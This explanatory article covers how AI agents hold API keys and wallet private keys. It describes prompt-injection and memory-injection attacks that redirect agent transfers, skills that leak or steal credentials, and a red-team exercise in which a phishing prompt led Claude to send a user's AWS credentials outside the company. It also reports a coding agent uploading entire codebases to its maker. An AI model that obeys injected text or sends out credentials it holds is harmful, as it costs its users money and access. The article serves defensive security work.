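# Security of AI agent plugins that hold private keys and API tokens

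## What is a credential plugin, and which parts of an agent can see the key?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model selects actions and ordinary software carries them out. Companies and individuals use agents to answer email, issue refunds, write code and trade cryptocurrency. Most of this work happens inside accounts, so an agent needs credentials, which are secrets that give access to a service or an asset. Examples include an API key (a string that identifies a program to an online service), an OAuth token, a password, and the private key of a cryptocurrency wallet. A credential plugin is the code that holds such a secret and uses it when the model requests an action.

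A language model can repeat anything in its input, and strangers can often influence that input. Many developers therefore practise credential isolation, which means keeping the credential out of the model's input and out of any place where code that the agent runs could find it. For example, the model requests a payment, and the plugin makes it without passing the key to the model. How much protection this provides depends on how the agent's parts are connected.

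### The agent loop

An agent runs in a loop. The software around the model, usually called the runtime, first assembles the context, which is everything the model receives as input: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, retrieved documents, the results of earlier actions and stored memory. The model then produces text. If the text has a certain structured form, the runtime treats it as a tool call, which is a request for an action that contains a tool name and argument values. A plugin executes the call, the runtime adds the result to the context, and the model runs again. The loop stops when the model produces an ordinary reply with no tool call.

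Tool calls are short. A sample call published with the July release of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, names the tool `search` and gives it one argument, "otters" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A payment call looks much the same, with a recipient and an amount as its arguments. The model only writes the call, and other code contacts the bank or blockchain.

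Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, put the loop into notation that makes it easier to see where a key sits. At time $t$ the context is

$$c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)$$

where $p_t$ stands for the users' prompts, $d_t$ for external data such as web pages and API responses, $k$ for the agent's fixed knowledge (no relation to keys) and $h_t$ for the history of past interactions. The model assigns a probability $P(\mathbf{a} \mid c_t)$ to each possible sequence of actions, and the agent takes the most probable one, $\mathbf{a}_t$. Many real systems draw at random from the distribution, which makes no difference to what follows. Executing the actions then produces the next context:

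$$c_{t+1} = \mathcal{F}(c_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$$

Under credential isolation the key appears nowhere in $c_t$. The plugin uses it inside $\mathcal{F}$, after the model has already settled on $\mathbf{a}_t$.

### Plugins, skills and MCP servers

Developers package tools in several ways. ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media, calls its packages "plugins". According to its *Architecture* documentation, a plugin bundles actions (what the agent can do), providers (what it can see) and services (what it can connect to), all of which load into the agent's own runtime.

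An MCP server is a separate program that offers tools over the Model Context Protocol, running either on the same machine as the agent or on somebody else's. Under the protocol's specification, the agent's software requests a list of tools and receives each tool's name, description and schema of permitted arguments. It calls a tool by sending a second type of message. The project counts nearly half a billion downloads a month across its main developer kits, so many agents now get their tools this way.

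A skill is lighter, and in the Agent Skills format it is a folder containing an instruction file, `SKILL.md`, and any scripts or reference material the author adds. Anthropic created the format and published it as an open standard in December 2025 (*Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, 2025).

All three put text into the context describing what the model can do, and all three can lead to code running outside the model. (A skill with no scripts works only through tools the agent already has.) The code is the part that matters for credentials. A credential plugin is code outside the model that holds a credential and uses it to carry out the model's requests, wherever the code runs and whatever its vendor calls it. The Model Context Protocol specification describes the protocol's tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them automatically. It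 also recommends that a human be able to refuse a call, but the protocol doesn't enforce this.

### What a thief gets from a copy

Credentials differ in how they travel and in what a copy is worth.

Most API keys are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. The plugin has to send the token with every request, so any machine that handles the decrypted request can record it. A thief can then do whatever the owner's program could do with the token, until it expires or the owner revokes it.

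Some bearer tokens are identifiers that people may not think of as credentials. For example, a shopping tool may return a basket identifier, which is deliberately kept in the model's context so the model can pass it back on later calls. If the server doesn't check who is calling, anyone who has the identifier can open the basket. The Model Context Protocol specification classes the identifier as a bearer token in that case, and advises developers to make it hard to guess and limit its lifetime.

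An authorization server issues an OAuth token to an application after the account's owner consents, without giving the application the owner's password. The token usually covers a stated list of permissions and expires, often within hours. Most OAuth access tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who steals a copy can use it within those limits. Applications often also hold a longer-lived token for obtaining new access tokens, and this second token is more valuable to a thief.

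A private signing key is a secret number that a program uses to sign a particular message, such as a transfer of 0.1 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) from one address to another. The program sends only the message and the signature, so the key never has to be transmitted. Someone who intercepts the message and signature gains very little, because the signature is not valid for any other message and a counter in each Ethereum transaction stops anyone from submitting the same transaction twice.

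The *EVM Plugin* connects ElizaOS agents to Ethereum and compatible blockchains. On the plugin's page, ElizaOS warns that the private key gives full control of the agent's wallet. Anyone with a copy of the key can transfer and trade tokens, deploy contracts and sign arbitrary messages. No issuer can revoke the key. An owner who notices the theft in time can only move the remaining funds to a new wallet, and nobody can reverse a completed transfer.

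Stealing the credential is the obvious attack. An attacker can also leave it where it is and work on the context.

### Writing into the context

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Patlan and colleagues sort the attacks by the part of $c_t$ that the attacker alters. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into $p_t$. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants them in $d_t$, perhaps in a web page or social media reply that the agent later reads and the user may never see.

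The weakness comes from how models take in text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that trusted instructions and untrusted data reach the model as a single stream of tokens, with no separation at the source. Developers can mark the untrusted parts, but only training makes the model treat those parts differently, and persistent attackers have kept finding ways around the markers.

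Many agents have persistent memory, a store of past conversations and actions that survives a restart. The runtime copies material from this store into later contexts. ElizaOS keeps its whole conversation history in one database, across users, sessions and applications. Memory injection means planting false records in such a store ($h_t$). An attacker with write access to the database can do this directly, but it is much easier to use a prompt injection in an earlier conversation and let the agent save the result, which doesn't require that access. Either way, the false record can affect a different person's request days later.

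Patlan and colleagues call all of these context manipulation. In their formal definition, which does not involve credentials, the attacker adds a bounded amount of material to the context, giving $c^*$, so that $P(\mathbf{a}^* \mid c^*)$ becomes high for an action $\mathbf{a}^*$ the attacker chose.

### One transfer, step by step

In ElizaOS's sample dialogues for its wallet plugin, the agent answers requests like "send 0.1 ETH to this address" by saying it will send the money right away. The code in the plugin's *Developer Guide* shows how the plugin handles such a request.

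The owner has already stored the private key in the agent's settings as `EVM_PRIVATE_KEY`. The runtime adds the incoming message to the context, and the model selects the transfer action. At this stage, the plugin looks up the key only to confirm that the wallet has one.

The plugin then calls the model again with a template that contains the recent messages, the wallet's balances and their total value in dollars. The template instructs the model to return the amount, recipient, token and chain. If the recipient doesn't have the form of a valid address, the plugin stops with an error. Otherwise, it builds the transaction, signs it and sends it to the Ethereum network, whose computers verify the signature and move the funds. Finally, the plugin adds a confirmation to the conversation with the amount, the address and the transaction's identifier.

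| Step | Access to the key | Recipient and amount |
|---|---|---|
| The owner sets up the agent | Owner and runtime | Still open |
| The user sends the request | None | The user proposes both |
| The runtime assembles the context | The runtime holds it in settings and leaves it out of the context | Still open; other messages and memories join the request |
| The model fills in the four values | None | **The model chooses both** |
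| The plugin checks the address | Plugin | No change; only a malformed address fails |
| The plugin signs and sends | Plugin | No change |
| The network verifies and executes | None; it receives the signature | No change |
| The confirmation enters the context | None | Already final |

As the developers intended, the model never receives the key at either of its two turns. The plugin and the runtime can both read it. Other plugins probably can too, because plugin code in ElizaOS fetches a secret by passing its name to a general settings function, and the documentation describes no barrier between one plugin's secrets and another's. Stricter designs move the secret into a separate component called a credential broker.

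Some designs are laxer, such as *transfer_token*, an MCP tool listed in the Glama registry that requires the sender's private key as an argument. A model can't write a key into a tool call unless the key is already in its context, so every call to this tool exposes the key to the model, even if the tool doesn't store it, as the listing claims.

The right-hand column looks worse because the user only proposed a recipient, and the model made the choice from all the recent messages together. No later step compares the model's four values with what the user wrote. The address check only tests whether an address is well-formed, so it would accept an attacker's. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes the model in this position as an untrusted parser that turns text, some of it possibly hostile, into argument values, which the software downstream accepts as if they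 carried permission. ElizaOS's page on the plugin warns that there are no spending limits and that "any action the LLM selects will execute".

### The confused deputy

Computer security calls this the confused deputy problem, a name that comes from a 1988 paper by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to its home directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user was not allowed to access that file, but the compiler was, and it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

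A confused deputy is a program that has authority and is tricked into using it by someone who doesn't. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from both its operators and its user, but could not specify which it was relying on for a given write. In his view, the code was correct when written and became wrong only when the operators added the permission. The transfer code above has the same problem. It sends money to the address in its arguments, which is harmless until somebody connects a funded wallet and lets strangers' text into the context. An attacker then only has to supply an address, just as the compiler's user only had to supply a file name.

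Two principles from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) apply to this problem. Least privilege means every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Complete mediation means the system must check that every access to every object is authorized.

The traced transfer falls well short of least privilege, because it moved 0.1 ETH using a key that controls the whole wallet. Complete mediation is harder to assess. The Ethereum network checks every transaction for a valid signature, but the plugin will produce one for any well-formed call. The check therefore shows that the wallet's key signed the transfer, but not whether the wallet's owner wanted it.

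Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguished reading information without permission from changing it without permission, and pointed out that an intruder can change information without seeing it. For an agent with a wallet, access to the key is likewise separate from control over its use. In the transfer above, the runtime and its plugins can read the key, and the model can't. But the model controls how the key is used, along with anyone who can get text into its context.

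## How do keys end up in the model's context?

Without credential isolation, a key can reach the model in many ways. A user may paste it into the chat, a developer may write it into a prompt or a configuration file, or a plugin may print it by accident. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes what follows as a chain of five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence. The authors work for Corvic AI, and part of the paper tests the company's own credential vault, but the chain sorts known problems and doesn't depend on the product.

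### One pasted key

In the introduction stage, a user might paste the API key for their company's accounting service into the chat so that an office assistant can fetch last month's invoices.

Propagation starts before the agent has contacted the accounting service at all. Kenney and colleagues list the places where copies can end up:

- The model's context. The model remembers nothing between calls, so the runtime usually sends the key again on every later turn.
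- The conversation history, which the chat application stores so that the user can come back to it.
- Execution logs. If the model writes the key into a tool call, any software that records tool calls records the key too.
- Memory and vector stores (databases that retrieve text by similarity of meaning). A later conversation, possibly with a different user, can bring the key back into the context.
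- Generated code. If the user wants a script that fetches the invoices every month, the model may write the key straight into it, and the user may then publish the script.
- Error messages. A failed request sometimes comes back with the whole request attached, including the key.

Deleting the original message removes at most one or two of these copies. Most of these systems are designed to keep text and make it easy to find, which is unsafe for secrets.

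Copies also leave the company, because most agents send their context to an outside firm that runs the model. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, researchers at the security firm Dragos sent nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets to AI providers between July and November 2026, some through resellers of model access. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* points out that each secret appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have seen that prompt. Thieves took a couple of hundred fake keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, tried some within hours, and made tens of thousands of requests with them. Dragos found signs of compromise at three or more providers, but Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* cautions that this doesn't mean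 every provider leaks.

In its explanation, Together AI, a company that hosts models, said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential for one of its GitHub repositories, and that an outsider had used it to download stored samples of customers' prompts (reported in ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts*). The outsider would also have obtained any keys in those prompts.

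A key can end up in the model's context without anyone pasting it there. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports a finding that Grok's coding agent uploaded the entire codebase it was working on, including the full version history, to its maker, xAI. Version history keeps deleted files, so the upload included any key that someone had committed by mistake, even if they removed it years ago. xAI has since let users opt out of data retention, but the codebase is still uploaded unless they set a separate flag, `disable_codebase_upload`.

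The trigger is whatever causes the agent to reveal or misuse the accounting key. It could be a prompt injection hidden in an invoice, or an ordinary mistake, such as the model repeating the key in a summary email. At the execution stage, the damage depends on the key's permissions. If the key can only read invoices, the company loses some privacy, but a key that can also issue refunds can cost it money. The threat persists because the key is a bearer token, so a copy keeps working on the thief's computer after the company has shut the agent down.

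Real thefts can skip stages. The people who used Dragos's fake keys didn't have to manipulate a model, because they had the text of the prompts. Thieves can also use keys very quickly. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a honeypot, a set of decoy servers, from which attackers stole 53 planted AWS keys over six days. They tried to use each key on Amazon's service for running AI models within ten seconds of taking it. These keys were in files on a web server, not in an agent's context, but a thief who finds a key in a log can use it just as quickly, so an owner who waits for signs of misuse will be too late.

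Kenney and colleagues argue that isolation can prevent the introduction and propagation of keys by design, because a key that never enters the context or the agent's runtime leaves no copies there. They don't expect isolation to stop an agent from taking harmful actions that its credentials permit.

### Keys in configuration files

Developers often introduce keys before any user types a message. An MCP server that connects to an outside service needs a credential, and many setup guides suggest putting it in a configuration file. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid. Google API keys made up 19.2% of the valid secrets, and PostgreSQL connection strings made up another 14%. GitGuardian also found 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024.

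These figures come from a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets. Kenney and colleagues, discussing an earlier edition of the same report, point out that such totals depend on what the detectors recognise and how the company removes duplicates. The 2,117 valid keys matter more than the total of 24,008, because an expired key gives no access.

A key in a configuration file isn't yet in the model's context. It can get there if the agent opens the file, or if the server prints the key while running. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026), a study of MCP servers, describes one that wrote its bearer token to the log whenever debugging was on, and another that printed an authentication key directly to its output. (The study also treats placing an API key in a request header as a leak. That is how many API keys are supposed to travel, so not everything it flags is a fault.)

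### The agent-skills study

The most detailed evidence on leaks of this kind concerns skills. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills that SkillsMP, a large open marketplace, held on 12 February 2026. They defined a leak as exposing a credential to any recipient or channel that the skill neither declares nor needs, so a weather skill that sends its key to the weather service it names is not leaking it.

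They began with static analysis, examining the files without running them. They searched for terms such as `api_key` and the prefixes of well-known key formats, which ruled out 8,343 skills. In the remaining code, they looked for credentials passed to functions that print, save or transmit data. In the written instructions, they looked for passages that paired a credential with a verb like "send" or "store", or that resembled a prompt injection. This left 3,156 candidates.

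The researchers then used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run each candidate skill in its own sandbox, a container cut off from the rest of the machine. They planted mock credentials where a real user would keep them and marked each one so that they could trace a leaked key to the skill responsible. Every skill ran three times on an ordinary request and three times with hostile text in the material it processed, such as a web page containing an instruction to output the key. The researchers kept the 1,427 skills that showed signs of leaking in two of the ordinary runs or one of the hostile ones.

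The sandbox flagged many skills that were doing nothing wrong, because it can't distinguish an authorised request from a theft. Three of the paper's authors therefore compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation. They judged 907 skills benign, 437 negligent and 83 malicious. The 520 negligent or malicious skills make up about 3.1% of the sample and contain 1,708 separate issues. At the same rate, the whole marketplace would have about 5,200 such skills.

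The true rate could well be higher, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript in depth and stopped following a key once the program copied it to another variable. All the skills came from one marketplace, though, and others may have higher or lower rates.

Chen and colleagues describe 466 of the 520 skills as leaking during normal execution. By their own classification, though, 237 of the negligent skills behaved properly on ordinary requests and exposed a credential when the researchers fed them hostile text. The 466 skills all seem to leak while running, without the attacker needing special privileges.

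### Why printing a key gives it to the model

The 437 negligent skills account for 1,371 of the issues, which fall into four groups.

| Fault | Issues | Skills | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exposure, mostly debug logging | 1,007 (73.5%) | 352 | A Google Workspace skill printed its OAuth tokens |
| Hardcoded credentials | 249 (18.2%) | 107 | A web-scraping skill contained a set of live session cookies |
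| Insecure storage | 110 (8.0%) | 77 | Keys passed on the command line, where other programs can read them |
| Files left behind | 5 (0.4%) | 5 | A packaging skill wrote a private key to a shared temporary folder |

The 73.5% is a share of the issues in negligent skills. As a share of all 1,708 issues, it is 59%.

Leftover debug logging can put keys in the model's context. A developer trying to get a login to work prints the token to check that it arrived, then forgets to delete the line. In an ordinary program this does limited harm, because the token appears in the developer's own terminal or in a log. But an agent's scripts return their results to the model by printing them, so the runtime adds everything a script prints to the context, including the token.

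In the Google Workspace skill, a single statement printed both the access token and the longer-lived token used to obtain new ones. Anyone who could talk to the agent afterwards could ask to see them. The researchers confirmed the leak using an indirect prompt injection, so the attacker doesn't need to be in the conversation. From the context, the tokens can spread to every place the pasted accounting key reached.

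Existing security tools are poorly suited to detecting these leaks. A scanner that searches code for keys finds none in the Google Workspace skill, because the tokens exist only while the skill runs. Chen and colleagues attribute the leak in 397 of the 520 skills (76.3%) to the combination of written instructions and code. They recommend that runtimes remove anything resembling a credential from printed output before it reaches the model. This should work for keys with a recognisable prefix, but it may miss passwords that look like ordinary words.

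Hardcoded keys are a simpler failure, because anyone who downloads the skill can read them. In 72% of these cases, the project's history mentioned an AI coding assistant. Chen and colleagues suggest that the assistants are spreading bad practice, but this is hard to know without the same figure for skills that have no hardcoded keys. A large share of all new skills may have been written with AI assistants.

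### Why removing a key doesn't end the leak

After the researchers reported the problems, developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases, but the keys remained in more than 50 forks. A fork is an independent copy of a code repository, so deleting a key from the original doesn't remove it from the fork. Developers therefore have to revoke an exposed key at the service that issued it, which disables every copy of the key.

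Many keys leak without entering the model's context. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports on a scan of 224 million public repositories, collected by August 2025. When the company tried the credentials in July 2026, 543,699 still worked, and half of those had been public for more than 784 days. The most common type was a Google key with access to Gemini models (69,041 keys), according to Cybernews' *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue*. Truffle Security sells secret-scanning software, so these are also vendor figures, but it tested each credential against the service that had issued it.

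Agents add to the number of long-lived keys. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 live servers, of which 2,312 (29%) relied on static tokens or API keys. A static token typically stays the same until someone replaces it.

### Malicious skills and ambient authority

The 83 malicious skills were built to steal or to take over the machine, and 37.3% of them combined several techniques. One skill was presented as a weather forecast tool, but its script read the user's credentials file and sent it to the attacker. A skill for trading on the Bybit exchange contained a disguised command that downloaded more code that showed a fake macOS password prompt and monitored the clipboard for keys. Another hid its script inside a logo, where a reviewer would be unlikely to look, and collected cookies and other browser data.

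SkillsMP removed all 83 after the report. Forks are a problem here too. The researchers traced one malicious payload to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names.

The weather script could open the credentials file itself, without getting it from the model or the user. Many agent frameworks run skills on the user's machine with the user's permissions. A skill can then use the network and read key files such as `.env` and `.aws/credentials`. It can also read environment variables, which are named settings that programs inherit when they start and which often hold API keys. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning that a program may use any permission available in its surroundings without being granted it for the task at hand. Hardy's compiler had it too, because its permission to write in the home directory applied to any file name a user supplied.

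With ambient authority, installing a skill grants much more access than it appears to. Someone who installs a weather skill probably means to give it a city name and perhaps a weather key, but it receives every credential in the user's environment. MCP servers that run locally get the same access. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, gives the hypothetical example of a code formatter that reads the files it should format and also searches their parent folders for database passwords and API tokens.

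In attacks like these, the key may never enter the model's context. The model only starts the script, and the attacker's code reads the key and sends it out.

### The phishing exercise of February 2026

An agent can have ambient authority even with no malicious skill installed. Claude Code, for example, runs on the user's machine and can read files by default without asking for approval.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal security exercise in which a researcher played the attacker. The researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it, as a colleague might. The employee ran it in Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine setup work, but one step told Claude to read the file containing the employee's AWS credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeat runs.

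Anthropic trains its models to resist prompt injection and also uses classifiers, separate models that screen for attacks. These defences rely heavily on what the user intends, so they can detect an attack when a web page contains an instruction that the user never gave. In the exercise, the employee had supplied the instructions, so there was no mismatch to detect. Developers sometimes need to move credentials between machines, and judging from the context alone, this looked like one of those cases.

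Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same, but an experienced contractor might well question a step that sends cloud keys to an unfamiliar address. The 24 out of 25 figure measures how reliably one prompt worked, not how often similar phishing would succeed against other employees or with other wording, though a single success is enough to lose the credentials.

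The prompt nearly caused a second problem when staff shared it on Slack to discuss it, because some of the company's agents read Slack. Someone noticed this, and the team added a unique marker to the thread so they would know if an agent picked it up.

Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment work in this situation. A block on outgoing traffic to unapproved addresses would have stopped the transfer whatever the user wanted, and a file boundary could have kept the credentials out of Claude's reach. The credentials have to be kept from the code the agent runs as well as from the model, because a single shell command can read a file, encode it and send it without the contents entering the model's context.

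## How is the key kept away from the model, and has the separation held in tests?

Developers mostly use one of four designs to keep a key out of the model's context, and all but the simplest also keep it away from the agent's code. In three tests from the second half of 2026, the finished systems kept the key out of the sandbox where that code runs. But the builders ran all three tests themselves, and no skilled attacker had time to look for a way around the separation.

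| Design | Where the key lies | What the model and its code can read | What an attacker who controls the sandbox obtains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in the agent's own process | The agent's settings or environment variables | The model normally gets nothing; the code can read the key | The key |
| Placeholder proxy | A store on the host machine, outside the sandbox | A placeholder | Authenticated requests to approved hosts, while the sandbox runs |
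| Vault and tool proxy | A vault outside both the agent loop and the sandbox | Tool names and results | No stored token, but a chance to mislead the model through the sandbox's output |
| Signing service | Secure hardware, or shares held by several parties | A label for the key, and finished signatures | Signatures on messages the attacker chooses, if the sandbox can reach the service |

### Keys in the agent's own process

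ElizaOS uses the simplest design: the wallet plugin reads the private key from the agent's own settings. Operating systems don't isolate parts of a process from each other, so any plugin or generated script running in the same process can also read those settings.

The first version of Managed Agents, a hosted service for running agents, had the same weakness. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the agent loop, the credentials and the code that Claude wrote all shared one container. An attacker needed only a prompt injection that got Claude to read its own environment to steal the tokens, and could then use them to start new sessions without the original restrictions. Anthropic chose to move the tokens out of the container rather than narrow their permissions, because narrow permissions depend on guessing what Claude can't do with a limited token, and that guess becomes less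 reliable as the model improves.

Keys also tend to end up in several places when agents hold them directly. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment of agents, reports an audit that found credentials in shell start-up files, in `.env` files in the agents' workspaces, and in configuration files that any user of the machine could read.

Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, point out that a software vault such as HashiCorp Vault hides the key behind an interface but then delivers the raw key into the memory of the server that requested it. Anyone who can copy that memory has the key, so a vault helps only if the agent's code can't reach the program that receives the key.

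### A proxy that swaps a placeholder for the key

Docker, a maker of container software, offers sandboxes for coding agents. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the owner stores a key on the host machine, normally in the operating system's keychain. On a Linux machine without a keychain service, the key goes into an ordinary file, and any process that can read the file can take the key. Inside the sandbox, the environment variable that would usually contain the key contains a harmless placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. Many programs won't start without a key, but most of them accept the placeholder.

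Suppose an agent in such a sandbox has to open a pull request on GitHub with a token the owner has stored on the host.

1. Code in the sandbox prepares an HTTPS request to `api.github.com`, with the placeholder in the `Authorization` header. The request goes to a proxy on the host machine.
2. The proxy decrypts the request. HTTPS would normally hide the headers from everyone between the sandbox and GitHub. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes one way around this in a similar system: the proxy creates its own certificate authority for each sandbox, valid only for the hosts that have a stored key, and the sandbox trusts it. The proxy can then read the request and open a second encrypted connection to the real host, whose certificate it checks.
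3. The proxy compares the destination with its list of hosts for the GitHub token. Docker's list includes `api.github.com`, `github.com` and `gist.github.com`. A request to any other host goes out without the token, if the network rules let it out at all.
4. The proxy takes the real token from the host's store and overwrites the `Authorization` header with it.
5. The proxy forwards the request. GitHub receives an ordinary authenticated call and opens the pull request.
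6. GitHub's response comes back through the proxy to the sandbox.

Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* describes almost the same sequence for Agent Vault, the company's open-source credential broker. Agent Vault also identifies the calling agent before it selects a key, so several agents can share one broker. Infisical lists Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain among the companies with comparable systems.

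If malicious code sends every environment variable to its author, the author receives the placeholder `proxy-managed` instead of the GitHub token, and the placeholder is useless outside the sandbox. To use the token, the attacker has to send requests from inside the sandbox, and this access ends when the owner shuts the sandbox down. Until then, the proxy will authenticate whatever the code sends to an approved host. In an example from *Aegis OS* (2026), an agent's token is restricted to `api.github.com`, but the agent publishes private code there as a public snippet.

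Docker inserts keys only into HTTPS requests, because anyone along the route can read plain HTTP. A kit, an add-on that configures a sandbox, can turn off the masking of OAuth tokens, in which case the real token enters the sandbox.

The proxy also needs a rule for where in a request it may insert the key. In Docker's *Credentials* documentation from May 2026, the proxy replaced a custom secret's placeholder anywhere in traffic to the approved domain. By December, Docker had limited the replacement to named headers. Infisical's broker still replaces the placeholder anywhere in the request, so it works with services that expect a key in the web address or the body. But with this broader rule, code in the sandbox could write the placeholder into a comment on a GitHub issue. The proxy would then replace it with the real token, which GitHub would store and display.

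Services sometimes return the key in a response, for instance in an error message that repeats the request's headers. For custom secrets, Docker searches the response for the key in its original form and in three common encodings, and masks any match. The company warns that this can't catch everything. The filter doesn't inspect messages sent over WebSocket connections, which stay open in both directions, and it won't recognise a key that the service has split between two fields. It also doesn't apply to keys for the built-in services, such as GitHub.

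Developers can build the same separation without placeholders. In *Caging the Agents*, each agent has a companion container, called a sidecar, that holds all the credentials. The agent sends its request to a local address, and the sidecar adds the key and forwards the request to the outside service. The sidecar also limits how often the agent can make requests, which destinations it can reach and how much it can send. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the sidecar within those limits but does not get a copy of any key.

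The separation depends on how well the agent and the broker are isolated from each other. Infisical advises against running them as two containers on the same machine, because containers share the machine's kernel (the core of its operating system), and a single kernel flaw could expose every key. It also recommends that the broker be reachable only from the agent's private network. Otherwise, strangers could use it to make authenticated calls.

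Ghosh tested this kind of substitution in Tracekit Box, which runs each agent in its own virtual machine with no network card. The machine can reach the outside only through a few channels that the host controls. In October 2026 an automated suite ran 13 checks on real hardware, and the system passed them all. Two of the checks concerned credentials:

- A program in the virtual machine sent its placeholder to an approved test server in the approved header. The server received the real key, while the program could read only the placeholder.
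- The program then put the same placeholder into a different header, and the proxy blocked the request.

Each check covers one typical case. Ghosh looked for unusual cases by fuzzing, or automatically feeding a program many strange inputs, and reports nine flaws, all since fixed. One could have sent a real key to the wrong site. Ghosh also states that nobody has yet confined a capable agent this way and told it to escape. The 13 passes are good evidence that the substitution works as designed, but much weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who keeps looking for flaws.

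### A vault behind the agent loop

In a Docker sandbox, the agent loop runs alongside the code that the agent writes. Anthropic separated the two in the Managed Agents public beta, released in April 2026. The loop now runs outside the sandbox and calls it like any other tool, by sending a command and receiving text. If the sandbox crashes, the loop reports an error to Claude and can start a new sandbox.

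For tools that use the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic stores the owner's OAuth tokens in a separate vault. When Claude calls such a tool, the call goes to a dedicated proxy with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching OAuth token from the vault, contacts the outside service and returns the result. The OAuth token never reaches the sandbox or the loop, so even a fault that made the loop log its whole memory wouldn't reveal it.

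Anthropic handles Git, the version-control system most programmers use, differently. It uses a repository's access token to copy the repository into the sandbox at the start, then "wires" the token into the local Git remote, the stored address that Git uses for later uploads and downloads. Claude can push and pull code without handling the token. Anthropic states that tokens are never reachable from the sandbox, but doesn't explain how the remote achieves this. The missing explanation matters because an ordinary Git remote with a token in its address stores that address as plain text in the repository's files, where any script could read it.

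Claude Code on the web, an earlier Anthropic product, separates the key from the model more clearly. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the Git program in its sandbox holds a limited credential for a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy verifies this credential and checks that the code is going to the branch configured for the session before attaching the real GitHub token. The branch check goes further than credential isolation because it examines what the agent is about to do with the token.

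Claude Cowork, a desktop product, follows a similar pattern. The user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, and the virtual machine gets a more limited token for each session. Anthropic notes that the user can revoke this token without changing their own credentials.

Many command-line programs can't use a tool proxy because they expect a key in an environment variable. To support them, Managed Agents added placeholders like Docker's in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the owner registers a key with a variable name and a list of permitted domains. The sandbox holds a placeholder, and the real key is added to the request at the edge of the network.

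Much of the protection depends on the domain list, which the owner can switch off. Anthropic offers an "unrestricted" setting that inserts the key into requests to any host the session's network rules allow. In the April release, those rules allowed almost every host by default, according to hi120ki's *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*. An owner who left both settings open would lose most of the protection, because code in the sandbox could send the placeholder to an attacker's server and the substitution would deliver the real key.

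hi120ki's review, a personal blog post based mostly on the documentation, raises two other problems with the vault as it stood in April. The first is that the vault can't reduce a token's permissions. If the owner stores a Slack token that can both read channels and post messages, an agent that only needs to read receives the use of both. The second is that everyone in a workspace shares its vaults. Suppose Alice and Bob each store a token for Notion, a note-taking service. Bob can start a session that names Alice's vault, and the agent will then read and edit Alice's notes for him. Bob never sees her token and doesn't need to manipulate the model. hi120ki's solution is to let only administrators use the console and to give everyone else a separate interface that selects their own vault.

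Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains that placeholders work only for programs that send the secret itself, because the substitution happens after the request has left the sandbox. Some services, such as Amazon's cloud, instead expect the client to use its secret key to calculate a signature for each request. A program in the sandbox would calculate the signature from the placeholder, and Amazon would reject it.

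A proxy also can't insert a wallet's private key into a transaction, because the transaction contains only a signature. Something outside the sandbox has to sign it.

### Signing without handing over the key

A signing service receives a message and returns a signature. One example is an SSH agent, a helper program where programmers often keep the SSH keys they use to log in to servers and sign code. Docker can connect a sandbox to the SSH agent on the host, so that code in the sandbox can ask for signatures but can't read or copy the private key.

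Secure hardware offers stronger protection than the proxy designs, where the real key has to be in the proxy's memory for at least a moment. A hardware security module, a smart card or the security chip in a laptop can generate a private key internally and never release it. Software on the computer gets only a handle, a temporary number that stands for the key. To sign a message, the software sends the handle and the message to the device, which returns the signature. An attacker who copies the computer's entire memory gets the handle, which is useless outside the current session.

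Sambrook and Sovio of Huawei made such a keystore available to agents as an MCP tool. They then attacked the agents with a standard prompt injection from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, and compared the results with and without the hardware design.

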